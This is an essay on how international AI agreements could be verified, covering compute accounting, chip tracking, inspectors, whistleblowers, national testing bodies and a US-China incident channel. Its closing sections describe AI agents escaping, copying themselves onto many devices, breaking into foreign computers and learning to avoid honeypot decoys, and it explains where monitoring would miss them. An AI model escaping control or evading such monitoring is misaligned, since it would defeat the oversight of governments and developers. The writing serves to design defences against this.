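A developer could still train a model without declaring it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a check for this called *compute accounting*. The data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, and a verifier re-runs some of the registered jobs on computers that both sides trust to see whether the results match. The data centre then has to show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

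A verifier can account for enough of a data centre's computing to rule out a secret training run and still miss thousands of secret copies of a model. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, and a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million, so the verifier has to account for at least 92% of the total to rule one out. If it accounted for 95%, the other 5% would be equivalent to 5,000 chips working all year, enough to run 2,500 copies of a model that needs two chips per copy.

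Developers could also divide a training run among many smaller data centres, and better training methods reduce the computing power a run needs. For this reason, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, has advised lowering computing thresholds periodically. It also wanted to ban the open release of models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

A training threshold is a poor measure of self-improvement, which may come from thousands of small experiments. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation to address this by requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Someone would still have to check the disclosures, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures on automated research are self-reported.

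#### Checks in or beside chips

Timed messages can help to verify a chip's location. Several servers at known places send the chip a message, and it signs each reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives ten milliseconds after the server sent its message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Combining the distance limits from several servers narrows down the region. The method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it to reply from another machine.

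*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers three sources of evidence about what a chip is doing: chips that log their own activity, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. A verifier would compare these records with the work the data centre declared.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be enough for answering users' questions but too slow for the group to be used in a large training run with others. Because a running copy needs only the slow link, this wouldn't cap the number of copies, but it would make stealing the weights slower.

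These methods are at an early stage. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant add-on processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that many of the technologies still had to be built or tested against determined cheats. A year later, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* said the tools for slowing automated research were not yet available, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). It makes sense to fund the development of these tools while using the methods that already work.

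Equipment that monitors what a chip computes might also reveal a company's models and data. If it can also switch the chip off, whoever controls the equipment has power over every user. Baker and colleagues would restrict the checks to operations with thousands of chips running for months, keep the analysis confidential, and require several parties to approve any enforcement. The restriction would protect the privacy of small users, but the checks would miss anyone running a few hundred unauthorised copies.

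#### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors could start work as soon as governments let them in. They would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. They could test a random sample instead of every chip. If a company had replaced 100 of its 10,000 chips with dummies, testing 300 would find at least one dummy about 95% of the time. An inspector is also the best person to check an air gap. But inspectors can visit only the sites they know about, so they also need records of chip sales.

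Employees can reveal a hidden site, a false register or a suppressed incident report. If n people know about a violation and each has an independent chance p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person had a 1% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87% with 200 people, but only about 10% with ten. Automated research may weaken this check, because each task an AI system takes over could mean fewer human witnesses. The check also depends on people recognising a violation.

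Staff who report violations to a foreign or international body take a greater risk than those who report to their own country's regulator, since their government might treat it as spying. An agreement could bar countries from prosecuting people who use an approved, confidential channel. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and compare their answers. Intelligence agencies can investigate without anyone's permission, but they may be unable to show their evidence to other countries without revealing how they got it.

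### Who would do the checking

The international body in the scientists' October letter could verify compliance only if governments gave it the right to enter laboratories and read their records. In a statement that Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reprints, the scientists who met in Venice in 2024 had proposed that the body first ensure countries adopt a few basic measures, such as registering models, and later set standards for verification. That order makes sense while most of the technical methods for verification are unfinished.

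#### Canada's technology stability board

Canada has proposed the nearest equivalent among governments. In September 2026 its prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a global "technology stability" body (CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026)). Evan Solomon, the AI minister, discussed it with his G7 counterparts on 22 September and said the body would evaluate models before their release (Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). Alex Riehl of BetaKit writes that it would also include incident reporting. On 3 December, Solomon said the body was urgently needed but wouldn't say whether it was certain to go ahead (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)).

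Countries could set up a board for AI modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. It wouldn't need a treaty, so it could start quickly. However, the Financial Stability Board can rely on national regulators who already have the power to examine banks' books. Few countries have comparable powers over AI laboratories. Most of the leading laboratories are in the United States, whose president has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

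Dario Amodei asked for looser antitrust rules so that companies could cooperate on safety. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few Silicon Valley firms might then set the standard and shut out their rivals. A board of governments would answer part of this objection, as long as it didn't let the largest companies design its tests.

#### Testing in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute already tests models from several foreign companies, often before release, so it can compare one generation with the next. Its testers took minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules but several hours to find one for a later generation, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

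The institute relies on companies and the US government for this access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that in September 2026 the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities had judged them secure. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. The administration lifted the block in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. When Bloomberg asked him whether the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

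Britain and the United States could have tested the American models at the same time, so Washington didn't need to keep Britain out, though it had an understandable reason for wanting to test them first. A written agreement guaranteeing a testing period would make another sudden block less likely. Britain could seek one during its G20 presidency, which it plans to devote mainly to common AI standards.

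Testing a model shows what it can do, not whether its developer contains it properly or how many copies are running. The institute also has to know that it received the model the company uses. A computer can reduce a weights file to a short code, or *fingerprint*, that changes if the file changes. Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests in a protected part of a chip that can confirm the model is the same without revealing its weights. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a government trying to cheat.

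#### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. China confirmed this the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost the same except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither statement, as quoted, defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

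In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and keeping AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Another meeting was due in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

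Such a channel would be most useful if an agent escaped from one country and broke into computers in the other. The victim might take it for a deliberate attack, and a prompt warning could prevent retaliation. The warning could include the fingerprint of the missing weights, so that cloud companies in the other country could look for the file without receiving the model. Even a slight change to the weights would make that search fail, so the warning should also describe how the agent behaves. But the channel would not help find an incident that a government chose to hide.

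The new export rule makes cooperation harder. It came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The rule lets American officials learn more about where chips go, but it gives Chinese companies a reason to hide them. Verification under a treaty would work better if both countries accepted the same checks and gained something from passing them, such as easier access to chips.

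### The comparison with nuclear inspection

In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio and others called for an AI treaty with a compliance commission similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA (PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023)). In most countries with civilian nuclear programmes, the government declares its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors measure the material, seal containers and compare what they find with the records. Removing plutonium from a store reduces the amount left for them to measure. The agency uses eight kilograms of plutonium as its rough measure of what a first bomb requires.

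Model weights are harder to account for than plutonium because making another copy takes only storage space, not a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Someone with an ordinary one-gigabit connection could copy a 119-gigabyte model in about 16 minutes and leave the original in place. An inspector who found every authorised file where it should be would therefore still not know whether unauthorised copies existed.

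Supporters of inspection reply that advanced chips are scarce, even if model weights aren't. Only a few factories make the chips, each chip is in only one place at a time, and a large model can't run without them. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres.

Tracking chips would work well for the largest models. Each loaded copy of GLM-5.2 would need at least 13 H100s uncompressed, so a thousand copies would need at least 13,000, which would be hard to hide from someone tracking chips. Tracking would work less well for Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one H100. A thousand copies could run on chips belonging to a thousand different owners, none of whom would reach any threshold. A model that runs on television boxes needs no advanced chips.

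Tracking chips is still useful because small models make too many mistakes to spread reliably on their own. It will probably become less useful as these models improve. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has not fallen rapidly, but the computing power needed for a given ability could. If better methods cut that computing power by two-thirds every year, a task that takes 10,000 chips now would take about 123 in four years.

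*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances while preserving access to safe current applications. A halt would slow the development of self-copying models but wouldn't remove the models that already exist. Inspectors could check much of the halt by monitoring chips, but they would need another way to find small self-copying models already in circulation.

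That search would resemble disease surveillance, in which health agencies look for outbreaks without trying to count every virus. Security companies already set up *honeypots*, decoy computers that look vulnerable and record whoever breaks in. If one in every 1,000 vulnerable devices were a decoy and escaped copies chose their targets at random, there would be a 95% chance that at least one copy had hit a decoy after 3,000 attempts in total. An agent that learned to recognise decoys could avoid them. Countries could share what their decoys detect without opening their laboratories to each other.
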